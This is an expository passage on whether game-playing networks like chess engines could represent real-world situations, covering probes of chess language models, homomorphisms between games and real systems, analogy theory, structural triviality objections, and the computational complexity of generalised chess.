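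For most facts about the world, the ratio is practically one. People could have invented exactly the same game if gravity were 10% weaker or if water boiled at a different temperature. So could beings with six limbs, or beings with no oxygen in their air. A reasoner can't use the rules to tell these worlds apart, however long it thinks, because the rules don't correlate with the differences.

All these guesses depend mostly on ideas about what beings, games and wars are like, which the reasoner must already have. AlphaZero's training gives the network no reason to form theories about who made the rules.

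### Traces of people in game records

Records of human games come from real people, so they could hold far more information about the outside world than the rules do. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, or 6.6 billion symbols. With 1,968 possible moves, each symbol can carry at most about 11 bits, so the collection could hold up to 72 billion bits, almost seven million times the length of Toledo's program. The real figure is much lower because many moves are predictable, but some of the remaining information depends on who was playing.

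One such fact is the players' skill. Karvonen trained his networks on 16 million Lichess games without showing them the players' ratings. He then trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right in 90.5% of cases for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one. On untrained networks with random weights, it reached about 70%, so training added roughly 20 percentage points. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050, the range that includes most Lichess players, also made the task easier. A probe that estimated White's exact rating was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for an untrained network.

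Karvonen also tested whether the networks use this estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference to push the networks towards stronger or weaker play. In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger network beat the weakest level of Stockfish 16.7% of the time, and pushing it towards stronger play raised this to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the same push raised the win rate only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but pushing towards weaker play cut it to 11.9%. He suggests that the network treats random opening moves as a sign of weak players and continues as such players would, in which case some of its bad moves may be accurate predictions of how people play.

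Other researchers have set out to make such predictions. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a family of nine networks, each trained on games by players in a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. Maia matched human moves much more often than ordinary engines did, and each network did best on players near its own band. Players often choose a move simply because it is good, and a strong engine can predict such moves from the rules alone, so Maia's advantage over engines has to come from the game records. The same team trained a separate network to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake, and it did better than simpler methods.

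Zhang and colleagues later compared Allie with Maia on 884,049 positions, leaving out openings and moves made in a hurry. For each position they used the Maia version closest to the players' ratings. Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves and Allie 55.7%. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. One version of Allie searches longer where it predicts a person would think longer. In a trial of several systems over 7,483 online games, that version came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average. But some of Allie's information may come from outside chess, because its training started from the weights of GPT-2, a language model trained on ordinary text.

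Game records can also reveal who was playing. In 2021 McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported that a network given 100 games by a player could pick that player out of thousands of candidates with 98% accuracy. A personal style is a fact about a real person, and self-play could not reveal it. But the network identifies the person only by their style of play, and it needs a labelled game to attach a name. It could learn the player's age or occupation only if these affected the moves, and even then someone would have to supply the meaning of the pattern.

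## What it takes for a game state to stand for a real event

Chess contains few facts about the outside world, but a position could still stand for a real situation if the game and the real system change in the same way, as Kelvin's tide predictor and the sea did. To use a game this way, someone has to decide which real situation each position represents and which real action each move represents.

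### The condition in symbols

Let w be a state of some real system and a an action that someone can take in it. T, which earlier stood for the transition rule of chess, now describes the real system, so T(w, a) is the real state after the action. R is the game's transition rule. A mapping has two parts: f assigns a game state to every real state, and g assigns a move to every real action. It is exact if, for every w and every action a available in w,

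f(T(w, a)) = R(f(w), g(a))

Someone can act in the world and then translate the result into a game state, or translate first and then make the corresponding move in the game. If both orders always lead to the same game state, the mapping from real states to game states is a *homomorphism*. It may assign one game state to many real states, which is how a model leaves out detail. If it is one-to-one and holds in both directions, it is an *isomorphism*.

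The equation allows someone to plan in the game and act in the world. They translate their real situation into a position, find moves m₁, m₂, …, mₙ that lead to a position standing for their goal, and look for a real action a₁ with g(a₁) = m₁. After they take that action, the equation guarantees that the real situation still corresponds to the position on the board. They can repeat this for each remaining move until they reach the goal.

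A plan can fail to translate even if the equation holds everywhere. It might include castling when no real action corresponds to castling, or win a queen when that stands for nothing anyone wants. Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* excludes both problems by definition. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning, in which each action brings a reward and chance may affect the next state. Every move available in the game must have at least one real action behind it, and matching actions must earn the same reward. The probability of reaching a game state must also equal the combined probability of reaching the real states it stands for. Under these conditions, the best strategy in the game translates into a best strategy for the real problem.

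Ravindran and Barto also let g depend on the state. In their example, a grid is symmetric about its diagonal, so going east from cell A is equivalent to going north from its mirror image, cell B. The mapping merges A and B into one cell, where "east" means east if the real cell is A and north if it is B. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 paper, uses a different definition that requires only a linear relationship between the long-run values of the states in the two systems.

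A mapping can also satisfy the equation and be useless. If the game has only one position, every real state maps to it and the two sides of the equation are always equal. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* when they trained networks to find a mapping and a simplified game together. They had to add a term to the training loss that pushes the images of different states apart.

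Philosophers call the use of one thing to learn about another *surrogative reasoning*, a term that Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* credits to Chris Swoyer. In Contessa's example, a traveller with a 1930s map of the London Underground would conclude that no direct train runs from Euston to Oxford Circus. The inference is *valid* because it follows from the map as people normally read it, but it is not *sound* because the Victoria line now connects the two stations. For a game, the choice of f and g determines which inferences are valid, and those inferences are sound only where the equation holds.

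A game state doesn't stand for a real event just because someone declares that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) discusses a salt shaker that a diner declares to be Madagascar. Nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the shaker. If the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and right stands for east, a guest can at least infer that Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but only because somebody put the shaker to the right of the mill to match the geography.

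### A meeting that moves like a rook

An office has eight meeting rooms, a to h, and eight one-hour slots, 1 to 8. A meeting takes up one room for one hour, and each change to the booking alters either the room or the hour. A rook on an empty board behaves in exactly the same way, since each of its moves changes either the column or the row. (A real chess position would also have kings and an opponent, so this example borrows only the rook's rule of movement.)

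Let f map a meeting in room c at hour 2 to the square c2, and let g map a change of room to a slide along the row. If the meeting moves to room g at the same hour, f maps it to g2. A rook that slides from c2 to the g column also lands on g2. The two results match in all 896 cases (14 moves from each of 64 squares), and the mapping is one-to-one, so it is an isomorphism.

Anything one can prove about the lone rook is therefore true of the meeting. From any square, the rook can reach 14 others in one move and the remaining 49 in two, so the office can move the meeting to any room and hour in at most two changes. When it takes two, there are exactly two ways to do it. The rook can get from c2 to g6 through g2 or c6, and the office can change the room first or the hour first. The colours of the squares correspond to nothing about the meeting, but they don't affect how the rook moves.

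A white pawn on e2 can stand for someone else's booking of room e at hour 2. The pawn blocks a white rook on c2 from moving to g2, but the meeting can still move from room c to room g, because a booking in room e doesn't prevent that. The left side of the equation therefore gives g2, while the right side gives no result because the rook's move is illegal.

The mapping can still be used to show that a plan will work in the office, but not that a plan is impossible. A rook can't stop on a square that its own side occupies, and a meeting can't take a slot that someone else has booked, so every route open to the rook is also open to the meeting. But the meeting can sometimes move when the rook can't. In the normal starting position, the rook on a1 is blocked by the knight beside it and the pawn in front of it. A meeting in room a at hour 1, with the two neighbouring slots booked, can still move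 to up to twelve other slots in a single step. The inference from the board that the meeting is stuck is valid in Contessa's sense, but not sound.

Black pawns would fit no better, because the rook can capture them, and moving a meeting doesn't normally delete someone else's. The equation would hold again if the rook could jump over pieces, as a knight does, but the game would no longer be chess, and whatever an engine had learned about blocked lines would be wrong in it.

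### Chess and war

People often compare chess with war. Nobody can write down T for a war, so nobody can check the equation state by state. But we can ask which conclusions from chess depend on a rule that war doesn't share.

Chess players take turns and can't pass. Some endgames are lost only because the defender has to move and every available move gives something up. A commander can usually stay put, so conclusions from these endgames don't carry over. Neither do exact move counts, such as reaching a square one move before the opponent. The fork carries over better. If a single reserve unit has to protect two threatened towns and can't reach both in time, one gets no help, whether or not the armies take turns.

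Both players also see the whole board, so a chess-trained adviser would have no reason to value scouts or decoys. It would also have no reason to be unpredictable, because a winning move in chess still wins if the opponent knows it is coming. An army choosing between two mountain passes while the enemy chooses which one to guard does need to be unpredictable. However, a plan that beats every possible reply still works if the enemy sees less, because whatever they do is one of those replies, though it may well fail if one's own side sees less, because the right next step depends on what the enemy did.

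Nothing on the board happens by chance. A rook that captures a pawn always removes it, whereas an assault on a hill may fail. If each capture in a five-capture combination succeeded 90% of the time, the whole combination would succeed 59% of the time. A plan that is certain to win in chess would therefore, at best, probably succeed in war. Conclusions about what happens after an action succeeds are more reliable. If a garrison depends on one bridge and the bridge falls, the garrison is cut off, however uncertain the attack on the bridge was.

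The powers of chess pieces are also fixed. Military units get tired, run out of fuel and fight differently in mud, so the rule that a rook is worth about five pawns has no stable military equivalent. The advice to trade pieces when ahead, however, rests partly on arithmetic. Ten pieces against eight is a small advantage, but six even trades leave four against two, which is twice as many. The same arithmetic applies to armies that lose similar units one for one and can't replace them, but someone would have to check that a particular war meets those conditions.

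The conclusions that carry over involve a few parts, such as one reserve and two towns. Ravindran and Barto describe a similar situation in a grid world where the task is to collect five objects from five rooms and reach the corridor. The whole task can't be usefully simplified, but the rooms are alike, so one simplified model of fetching an object and leaving works for all of them. They call this a *partial* homomorphism, and a general can probably get no more than this from chess.

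### Why relations count for more than looks

Chess and war share words such as king, knight and attack, but those shared words had no bearing on which conclusions carried over. Gentner (1983) explains why in *Structure-Mapping*, a psychological theory of analogy. She distinguishes attributes, which describe one object (x is large), from relations, which connect two or more (x collides with y). Higher-order relations connect other relations, for instance when one collision causes another. When people interpret an analogy, they discard the attributes and try to keep the relations. They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, a preference Gentner calls the *systematicity principle*.

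Gentner's main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. People carry over the idea that the smaller body revolves around the more massive one because of the attraction between them. They don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. They also don't carry over the relation that the sun is hotter than the planets, because it has nothing to do with why the planets revolve.

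A fork has the same kind of structure, because the double attack and the limit of one move together cause the loss of a piece. Two fires and a single fire engine can share this structure, though they look nothing like a chessboard. A chess knight and a medieval knight have a name and a horse in common, but only the chess piece is restricted to L-shaped moves. Gentner calls such a resemblance a "mere appearance match", like that between a sunflower and the sun.

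The equation shows why the preference for relations makes sense. It contains only states, actions and results, so f can drop an attribute that never affects what happens next, such as the colour of a rook's square. If f drops a relation that does affect what happens next, the two sides of the equation will eventually differ.

A well-connected system of relations can still mislead. In chess, blocking is part of such a system, because a piece in the rook's way stops it from passing and therefore from defending the squares beyond. By the systematicity principle, people should readily apply all this to the booked meeting room, where it is false. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a more recent summary of the field, describes analogy as an inductive process whose conclusions may be wrong. People therefore have to check that the correspondences are consistent, that the conclusions don't contradict what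 they already know about the new case and, if they have a goal, that the conclusions are relevant to it. They need to know about meeting rooms to catch the error about blocking.

### How small mismatches add up

Few real systems match a game as exactly as the meeting does. Suppose each step of a plan has a probability of 0.95 of matching the game, independently of the others. The probability that n steps all match is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten steps and 13% for forty, a typical number of moves for each player in a chess game. For a forty-step plan to have a 90% chance of matching throughout, each step would need a probability of about 0.997.

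Mismatches between the game and the real situation are often not independent. If they all come from one booked room, every plan that needs the room fails, while plans that avoid it are unaffected. Checking the real situation after each step and translating it into a new game state also helps, because the next move then at least starts from the right position.

Looking again doesn't remove the problem, though, because the game still gives a wrong picture of where each action leads. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, work out how much this can cost someone who observes the real state before every action. They show that the long-run reward lost by following the game's best strategy is at most

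2/(1 − γ) × (Kᵣ + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × Kₚ/2)

Here Kᵣ is the largest mismatch in rewards, Kₚ is the largest total mismatch in the probabilities of the next state, and δ is the range of rewards in the game. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward n steps away count γⁿ times as much as an immediate one.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and match perfectly, but each action leads somewhere unexpected 5% of the time, so Kₚ/2 is 0.05. With γ = 0.5, only the next couple of steps matter much, and the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible total of 2. With γ = 0.9, rewards ten steps away still matter, and the bound on the loss rises to 9 out of a possible 10, which guarantees almost nothing. Without discounting, the loss can be unbounded.

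This is a worst case, and the true loss may be zero. A strategy depends only on which action ranks highest, so the game can have all the values wrong and still lead to the right action. Ravindran and Barto also note that their definition allows an approximate homomorphism from any decision process to any other, though most would be useless. A mapping from chess to a real problem therefore proves little by itself. Its value depends on how small the mismatches are, and measuring them requires observations of the real system.

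### Who supplies the mapping

In the meeting example, a designer who knew both the office and the rook wrote the mapping, f and g, by hand. A program can do some of this work. The networks that van der Pol and colleagues trained learned their own mappings, and the plans they made in the simplified system worked in the original one. But they learned from recorded transitions in the original system, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and a chess network has no such records of an office.

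Data that pair boards with text are another source. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, collected 245,000 games with written comments, which gave them 1.3 million such pairs. They used these to train ChessCLIP, which has one network for boards and moves and another for text. Training makes the networks' outputs similar when a comment belongs to a position and dissimilar when it doesn't. ChessCLIP can then choose a move in a given position by trying every legal one and keeping the one that best fits a written description.

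Their other model is ChessGPT, the language model that the much smaller KinGPT beat at puzzles. It needs no separate network for boards because chess moves can be written as text, so it learns to predict moves the same way it learns to predict comments. On short move sequences from real games, it scored 99.5% at tracking the pieces, compared with 23.2% for the model it started from.

Both systems got their knowledge of language from earlier models. ChessGPT started from a language model with three billion parameters, and ChessCLIP's text network came from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with captions. The comments are also about chess. A typical one might be that Black wants to control the centre, which connects the position to other talk about chess but not to an office or a battlefield. Building a mapping to offices in this way would require positions paired with descriptions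 of bookings.

A mapping might also come from aligning the structures that two separate models have learned. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and compared their activations, two models at a time. If F₁ and F₂ are the activations of two models during the same games, they looked for a matrix M that makes MF₁ as close as possible to F₂. In one version, they found M by pairing activations from the same step of the same game, across 1,000 games. In the other, they used no pairs. Instead, they used another network to identify which model a set of activations came from, adjusted M until that network could no longer do so, and then refined the result.

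After alignment, the similarity between the models' activations ranged from about 69% to 97%, where 100% means they point in exactly the same direction. Alignment without pairs did about as well as alignment with them. Yuan and Søgaard take their results as evidence against the claim that a model trained on only one kind of input can't connect its symbols to anything else.

That seems too strong, because both models in every comparison had learned Othello. The method aligned two versions of the same game and didn't connect either to anything outside it. The similarity also doesn't show that the models had learned the rules well. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on artificial games chose an illegal move 24–38% of the time.

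The result suggests that a program could match two sufficiently similar structures without being told what corresponds to what. Even then, structure alone can leave more than one possible mapping. In the meeting example, rooms and hours play interchangeable roles, so a program that knew only the two structures couldn't tell whether the board's columns stand for rooms or hours. Pairing one change of room with one rook move would answer that question.

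Alignment also requires that somebody has already learned the real system. A model that knows only chess might represent every rook move perfectly, but it would contain nothing about rooms or hours for those moves to correspond to.

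## What decides how many mappings a game offers

Even if someone is willing to supply a mapping, one has to exist. The number of mappings a game offers can mean the number of ways it fits a single real system or the number of real systems it fits. These two numbers can differ greatly. A lone rook on an empty board fits the office meeting in more than three billion ways, but the meeting is only one real system.

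### Three billion ways to describe one meeting

The mapping in the previous section put room c in column c and hour 2 in row 2, but the rook's moves don't depend on that order. The eight rooms can go in the eight columns in any of 8! = 40,320 orders, and so can the eight hours in the rows. The rows could also stand for rooms and the columns for hours, which doubles the total to 2 × (8!)² = 3,251,404,800 mappings, all of them exact. Entry *A048617* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the same number for the symmetries of the rook's moves.

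A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling of its states and moves that leaves the transition rule unchanged. To see why the two numbers agree, suppose φ and ψ are two isomorphisms from the office to the board. Going from the board to the office by φ in reverse, and then back to the board by ψ, relabels the board without disturbing the rule, so it is a symmetry. Conversely, φ followed by any symmetry is another isomorphism. A game that fits a system exactly therefore does so in as many ways as the game has symmetries. If it doesn't fit, the number is zero. An office that let people postpone a meeting but never bring it forward would be such a case, since a rook can always go back the way it came. (Homomorphisms that merge states can be more numerous, because there may be several unrelated ways to merge them.)

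Full chess has far fewer symmetries than a lone rook, because shuffling the columns would break up the bishops' diagonals. In positions without pawns or castling rights, there are eight ways to rotate or reflect the board, counting the one that changes nothing. Exchanging the two sides' colours doubles that to 16. Pawns move in only one direction, so with pawns on the board just four relabellings remain: leaving everything alone, swapping left and right, swapping top and bottom while exchanging colours, and doing both swaps. Castling rights reduce the four to two by ruling out any left-right swap, which would put the white king on d1, when the rules allow castling only from e1.

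None of these relabellings adds to what one knows about the real system. Suppose ψ is φ followed by a symmetry σ. To predict the result of an action with ψ, one sets up the relabelled position, makes the relabelled move and gets the relabelled result. Translating back undoes σ, so the prediction is the same as φ's. All three billion mappings show that the office can move its meeting anywhere in at most two changes. Symmetries can still save work within a game. If White can force a win in some position, Black can force one in the same position with top and bottom swapped and the colours exchanged.

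### Strict rules fit fewer systems

A game becomes useful in more places only if it fits more systems, but rules that fit many systems tend to give little information about any of them. One can count this exactly for systems with four labelled states and a single possible action, such as waiting. The transition rule assigns each state one of four next states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 such systems.

Knowing only that a system is one of the 256 is almost useless. Some state must repeat by the fourth step, since there are only four, but it could be any of them. If no two states lead to the same next state, only 4! = 24 systems remain, the permutations. In each of them, one can work out the past as well as the future, and every state returns within four steps. If the system must also pass through all four states before it repeats, only 3! = 6 systems remain. Every state then returns after exactly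 four steps, and the system eventually gets from any state to any other.

Picking out one system from 256 takes 8 bits. Learning that the system is a permutation supplies log₂(256/24), or about 3.4 of those bits, and learning that it is a single cycle supplies about 5.4. The remaining bits have to come from observing the system. The bits a rule supplies (its content) and the bits it leaves open (its breadth) always add up to 8, so a rule with more content applies to fewer systems.

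Symmetry also affects this count. There are 24 ways to label the states of a four-state cycle, but the cycle looks the same from each of its four states, so they produce only 24/4 = 6 different labelled systems. A four-state system in which nothing ever changes has all 24 symmetries, so all 24 labellings produce the same system. Among exact matches with a fixed number of states, a more symmetrical structure fits each system in more ways but fits fewer systems, so the rook's three billion mappings are not evidence that it will be useful elsewhere.

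### A structure that nature repeats

This arithmetic treats all 256 systems as equally likely, but real systems are not a random sample of conceivable ones. A very specific structure can apply widely if many real systems share it. The *harmonic oscillator*, which physicists use to describe a weight bouncing on a spring, is probably the best example.

Consider anything whose energy V depends smoothly on a position x and has a minimum at x₀. Near the minimum, Taylor's theorem gives

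V(x) = V(x₀) + V′(x₀)(x − x₀) + ½V″(x₀)(x − x₀)² + …

The first term is a constant and has no effect on the motion. The second is zero, because the slope at a minimum is zero. For small displacements the third term outweighs everything after it. With k = V″(x₀), the force is −V′(x) ≈ −k(x − x₀), and Newton's second law becomes

m × d²x/dt² = −k(x − x₀)

The solutions are x(t) = x₀ + A cos(ωt + c), with ω = √(k/m). The system swings back and forth with a period of 2π√(m/k), regardless of the size of the swing. The starting position and speed fix A and c.

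The derivation doesn't depend on what the system is made of. It applies to a pendulum, a ruler clamped to the edge of a desk, and two atoms in a molecule, with only k and m differing. But if V″(x₀) is zero, as for V = x⁴, the third term vanishes and the motion is not simple harmonic. Friction makes the swings die away, and large swings make the neglected terms significant. A pendulum released 20 degrees from the vertical takes about 0.8% longer per swing than the formula predicts, and one released at 60 degrees takes about 7% longer. Because this error shrinks with the size of the swing, one can tell in advance where the mapping will be accurate.

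No comparable theorem leads to the rules of chess, and there is no reason why a system, examined closely enough, should behave like a knight. The rules are conventions, and people have adopted others, for instance in Capablanca chess, which has a wider board and two extra kinds of piece. The full rules of chess hold only where people have agreed to follow them, such as in tournaments and on online servers.

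### The general part of chess

Some facts about chess also hold for many other games. Fraenkel (1996), in *Combinatorial Games*, defines a family of games in which two players move alternately, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part, and the game ends in a win for one side, a tie or a draw. Chess belongs to this family, and so does Nim, in which players take matches from several rows.

A method called *minimax* defines the best play in all such games that must end after a limited number of moves. Score a finished chess game 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. The value v of any other state follows from the states after it:

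v(s) = the largest v(T(s, a)) over all moves a, if White is to move
v(s) = the smallest v(T(s, a)) over all moves a, if Black is to move

Suppose White can capture a piece or make a quiet move. After the capture, Black has one reply that loses and one that wins. After the quiet move, every reply leads to a draw. The capture is worth −1 to White, because Black will choose the winning reply. The quiet move is worth 0, so White should make it. Since the automatic draw rules prevent a chess game from going on forever, one could in principle work back like this from every possible ending to the starting position.

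It follows that White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. *Solving chess* credits this to Zermelo's theorem and adds that nobody knows which of the three is true. According to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, the method of working backwards from the end of the game first appeared in a 1953 work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, although many writers wrongly credit Ernst Zermelo with using it.

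Minimax is general because it leaves out everything that distinguishes one game from another, which is most of what a player needs. In Nim, where the player who takes the last match wins, a player can write the number of matches in each row in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the row of three, which makes every count even. Fraenkel used Nim to argue that the huge number of possible moves can't be what makes chess hard, since moderately large games of Nim have more and are still easy to win. Both games have the same minimax equation, but knowledge specific to one, such as the binary method in Nim or how to attack a castled king in chess, doesn't help in the other.

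AlphaZero has the same division. For shogi and Go, its designers could reuse the parts that no network had to learn from chess, including the search for good moves.

Outside games, the equation is useful mainly as a guarantee. Someone who picks the action whose worst outcome is best gets at least that outcome, whatever the other side does. But this choice can be far too cautious if the other side isn't an enemy. A buyer who always expected the worst possible reply from the seller would never pay in advance.

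| Structure | What a system has to satisfy | Systems that fit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone rook | Each action changes one of two features, with eight values each, and nothing is in the way | The meeting and other systems with two such features | Any state is at most two actions away |
| Full rules of chess | Every rule on movement, capture, check and turns | Games of chess | The legal moves and the exact result of each |
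| Two-sided contest | Alternating turns, opposed aims, no chance, nothing hidden, a certain end | Chess, Nim and many other games, but few situations outside games | Each side has a best result it can guarantee |
| Harmonic oscillator | A smooth energy minimum with k above zero, small swings, little friction | Pendulums, springs, molecules and much else | The period, and the position at any later time |

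### Whether mappings are too cheap

The problem so far has been that chess fits too few real systems. Several philosophers have raised the opposite worry, that any structure fits anything large enough if there is enough freedom in choosing the mapping. A match with chess would then provide no information.

The mathematician Max Newman first raised this problem against Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world and not what its relations are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, pointed out that a collection can be given any structure that its number of members allows. For example, we can assign each of any 64 books to a square of a chessboard and call two books "linked" if their squares share a row or a column. The books then have exactly the structure of the rook's moves. Someone who knows only that some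 relation among the books has this structure knows only that there are 64 of them. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) applies the same reasoning to scientific theories rewritten to state only that some relations or other play the required roles.

In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Ioannis Votsis replies that Newman's charge of triviality does not establish that structural claims are uninformative. For a game, there is a simpler answer. The condition in the previous section uses T, the real system's own transition rule, which the person writing the mapping can't invent. Nobody can turn one book into another by moving it along a row. In the office, the relation "one change away" existed before anyone compared it to a rook's moves, and the claim that the two match could have been false.

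Hilary Putnam extended the objection to transitions. His argument, from an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, concerns *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a finite list of states and a rule for what comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains it with a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing, so the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into minutes, we can let A stand for all the physical states the rock passes through in the odd minutes, and B for all those in the even minutes. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. One could just as easily have the rock play chess by labelling successive minutes with successive positions from a recorded game.

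Chalmers answers that a real implementation must also match the computation in cases that didn't occur. The rock went from A to B, but with a slightly different breeze it might have ended up in an unlabeled state. The labels cover only the transitions that occurred. In the opening used earlier, White has 36 legal moves after h7h6, and the game record contains one of them. Nothing about the rock corresponds to the other 35. The equation for an exact mapping already includes Chalmers's requirement, because it has to hold for every state and every available action.

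He then finds that requiring these unrealised transitions isn't enough. A system with a clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it still satisfies the stricter definition for every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs helps, but a device that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs will implement every automaton with the same outward behaviour. Similarly, a notebook in which someone writes down each chess move satisfies the equation if f assigns to every list of moves the position it leads to. Adding a move to the list and then applying f gives the same position as applying f and then making the move. But all the rules of chess are in f rather than in the notebook.

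Chalmers excludes such cases by requiring the machine's state to have parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system that can vary independently. Chess pieces on a board meet this requirement, because the square e4 can be empty or occupied whatever is on d5. A notebook doesn't meet it, because no page corresponds to e4. He argues that very few physical systems will have the right arrangement of parts for a sufficiently complex machine.

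Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, still defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements one particular run of a program. He uses this to argue that computation can't explain feelings and experiences. Whether or not he is right, a single run is no use for planning, because a planner has to compare the move it will make with all the alternatives.

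### The same problem inside neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks have encountered a modern form of the objection. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats a network as implementing an algorithm if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour. To test this, researchers run the network on two inputs, replace part of its internal activity on one input with the corresponding part from the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. Before the replacement, they apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that each part of the algorithm corresponds to a separate part of the result.

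Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any such function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They also found such matches in experiments, including one where the task was to work out who receives something in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go out and John gives someone a drink, the recipient is Mary. Language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, passed the replacement test 100% of the time. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score.

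Most researchers use only linear maps, which the proof doesn't cover. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. For example, a model might correctly write "the key is" and "the keys are". Inside it, one direction in the activations separates men from women, and an unrelated one controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that ties the two directions together makes the model appear to use "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman", although it doesn't choose verbs by gender. The paper reports such false matches in real models, for agreement between words and for two-digit addition.

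This makes the evidence from networks that play board games a little harder to interpret. The problem affects the edits to Othello-GPT less than most, because the researchers trained their probe to read the board and not to produce particular changes in the moves. In general, a mapping needs to be tested on what would have happened if things had been different, but a flexible enough mapping can pass that test by doing the computation itself, so its complexity also has to be considered.

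### What a mapping costs

Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* proposes a way to do this. An interpretation of a physical system as a computer must preserve the counterfactuals, and rival interpretations are then ranked by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that generates them. A similar test works for games. If L is the length of the shortest description of something, and someone already knows the game, a mapping helps them describe a real system only if

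L(f and g) + L(exceptions) < L(the real system)

The exceptions are the cases where the game gives the wrong answer. Someone who doesn't know the game has to learn it first, so its rules also count towards the left side.

Putnam's rock fails this test badly. Its mapping is a list with one entry for every minute, so each new minute requires a new entry. The mapping predicts that at 12:05 the rock will be in the state called "bishop on b5", but that is just a name for whatever state the rock is in at 12:05. The oscillator does very well on the same test. To apply it to a new pendulum, one has to state what x stands for and give the value of ω, and the known formula then gives the rest of the motion.

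Describing the meeting as a rook saves almost no length. The mapping "rooms are columns and hours are rows" is much shorter than a table of all 896 possible changes, which takes 5,376 bits at 6 bits for each result. But the fair comparison is with the shortest direct description, and "each change alters either the room or the hour" is hardly longer than the mapping. The mapping could still save work if someone had already found out how many moves a rook needs and didn't want to do it again for the office. A sensible test therefore has to count computing time as well as length. If a real system did follow all the rules of chess, thousands of hours of an engine's calculations could be used for it once someone had stated this in one sentence.

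One objection is that a mapping's length depends on the language used to describe it. If the language has a word for "the rock's states in odd minutes", Putnam's mapping becomes short. Chalmers declines to rule out such states as unnatural, because he sees no objective way to draw the line. Nelson Goodman made a similar point about induction with the word "grue", which means green until some date and blue afterwards. In a language with enough such words, "all emeralds are green" becomes the more complicated hypothesis. Another objection is that the mapping from a computer's circuits to the software it runs can be very complicated, though nobody doubts that the software is running. These are good reasons not to use simplicity to decide whether a system *really* computes something. They matter less to a person who wants to use a game for a practical problem, since that person has to define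 any new words before using them.

### Chess positions that encode other problems

Time matters in a similar way when people use one computation to do another. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) considers using a waterfall to choose chess moves. Someone would have to translate the chess position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and translate its final state into a good move. Aaronson conjectures that any program that could do these translations could play just as well without the waterfall. He concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if a method too weak to solve either problem can translate between them.

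Chess on larger boards passes this test. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) studied boards of any size, with more pieces to match and without the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time at most 2 to the power p(n), where n is the size of the problem and p is some polynomial. "Complete" means that the chess problem is in this class and that a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it.

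A translator can turn a computer program into a position on a large chessboard in which White can force a win exactly when the program stops within 2ⁿ steps. A very wide range of problems in scheduling, logic and planning can be translated in the same way. Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants* notes that the proof doesn't need knights.

This looks like what someone hoping for transfer from chess would want, a mapping from almost any problem to a chess position. Unlike the waterfall mapping, this one can't be solving all the problems itself, because it takes only polynomial time and some EXPTIME problems provably take longer. A perfect player on boards of every size could answer all these questions.

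The encoding supplies everything that connects a chess position to the problem it represents. Constructing the position requires a complete and exact description of the problem, which the position then expresses in chess pieces. To encode a train timetable, one has to start with the stations, the trains and the constraints, none of which can be obtained from chess. The rules of chess act as a general-purpose machine for processing that description, much as a computer chip can run accounting software without containing any knowledge of tax law. Generalised draughts is also EXPTIME-complete, so it would work as well as chess.

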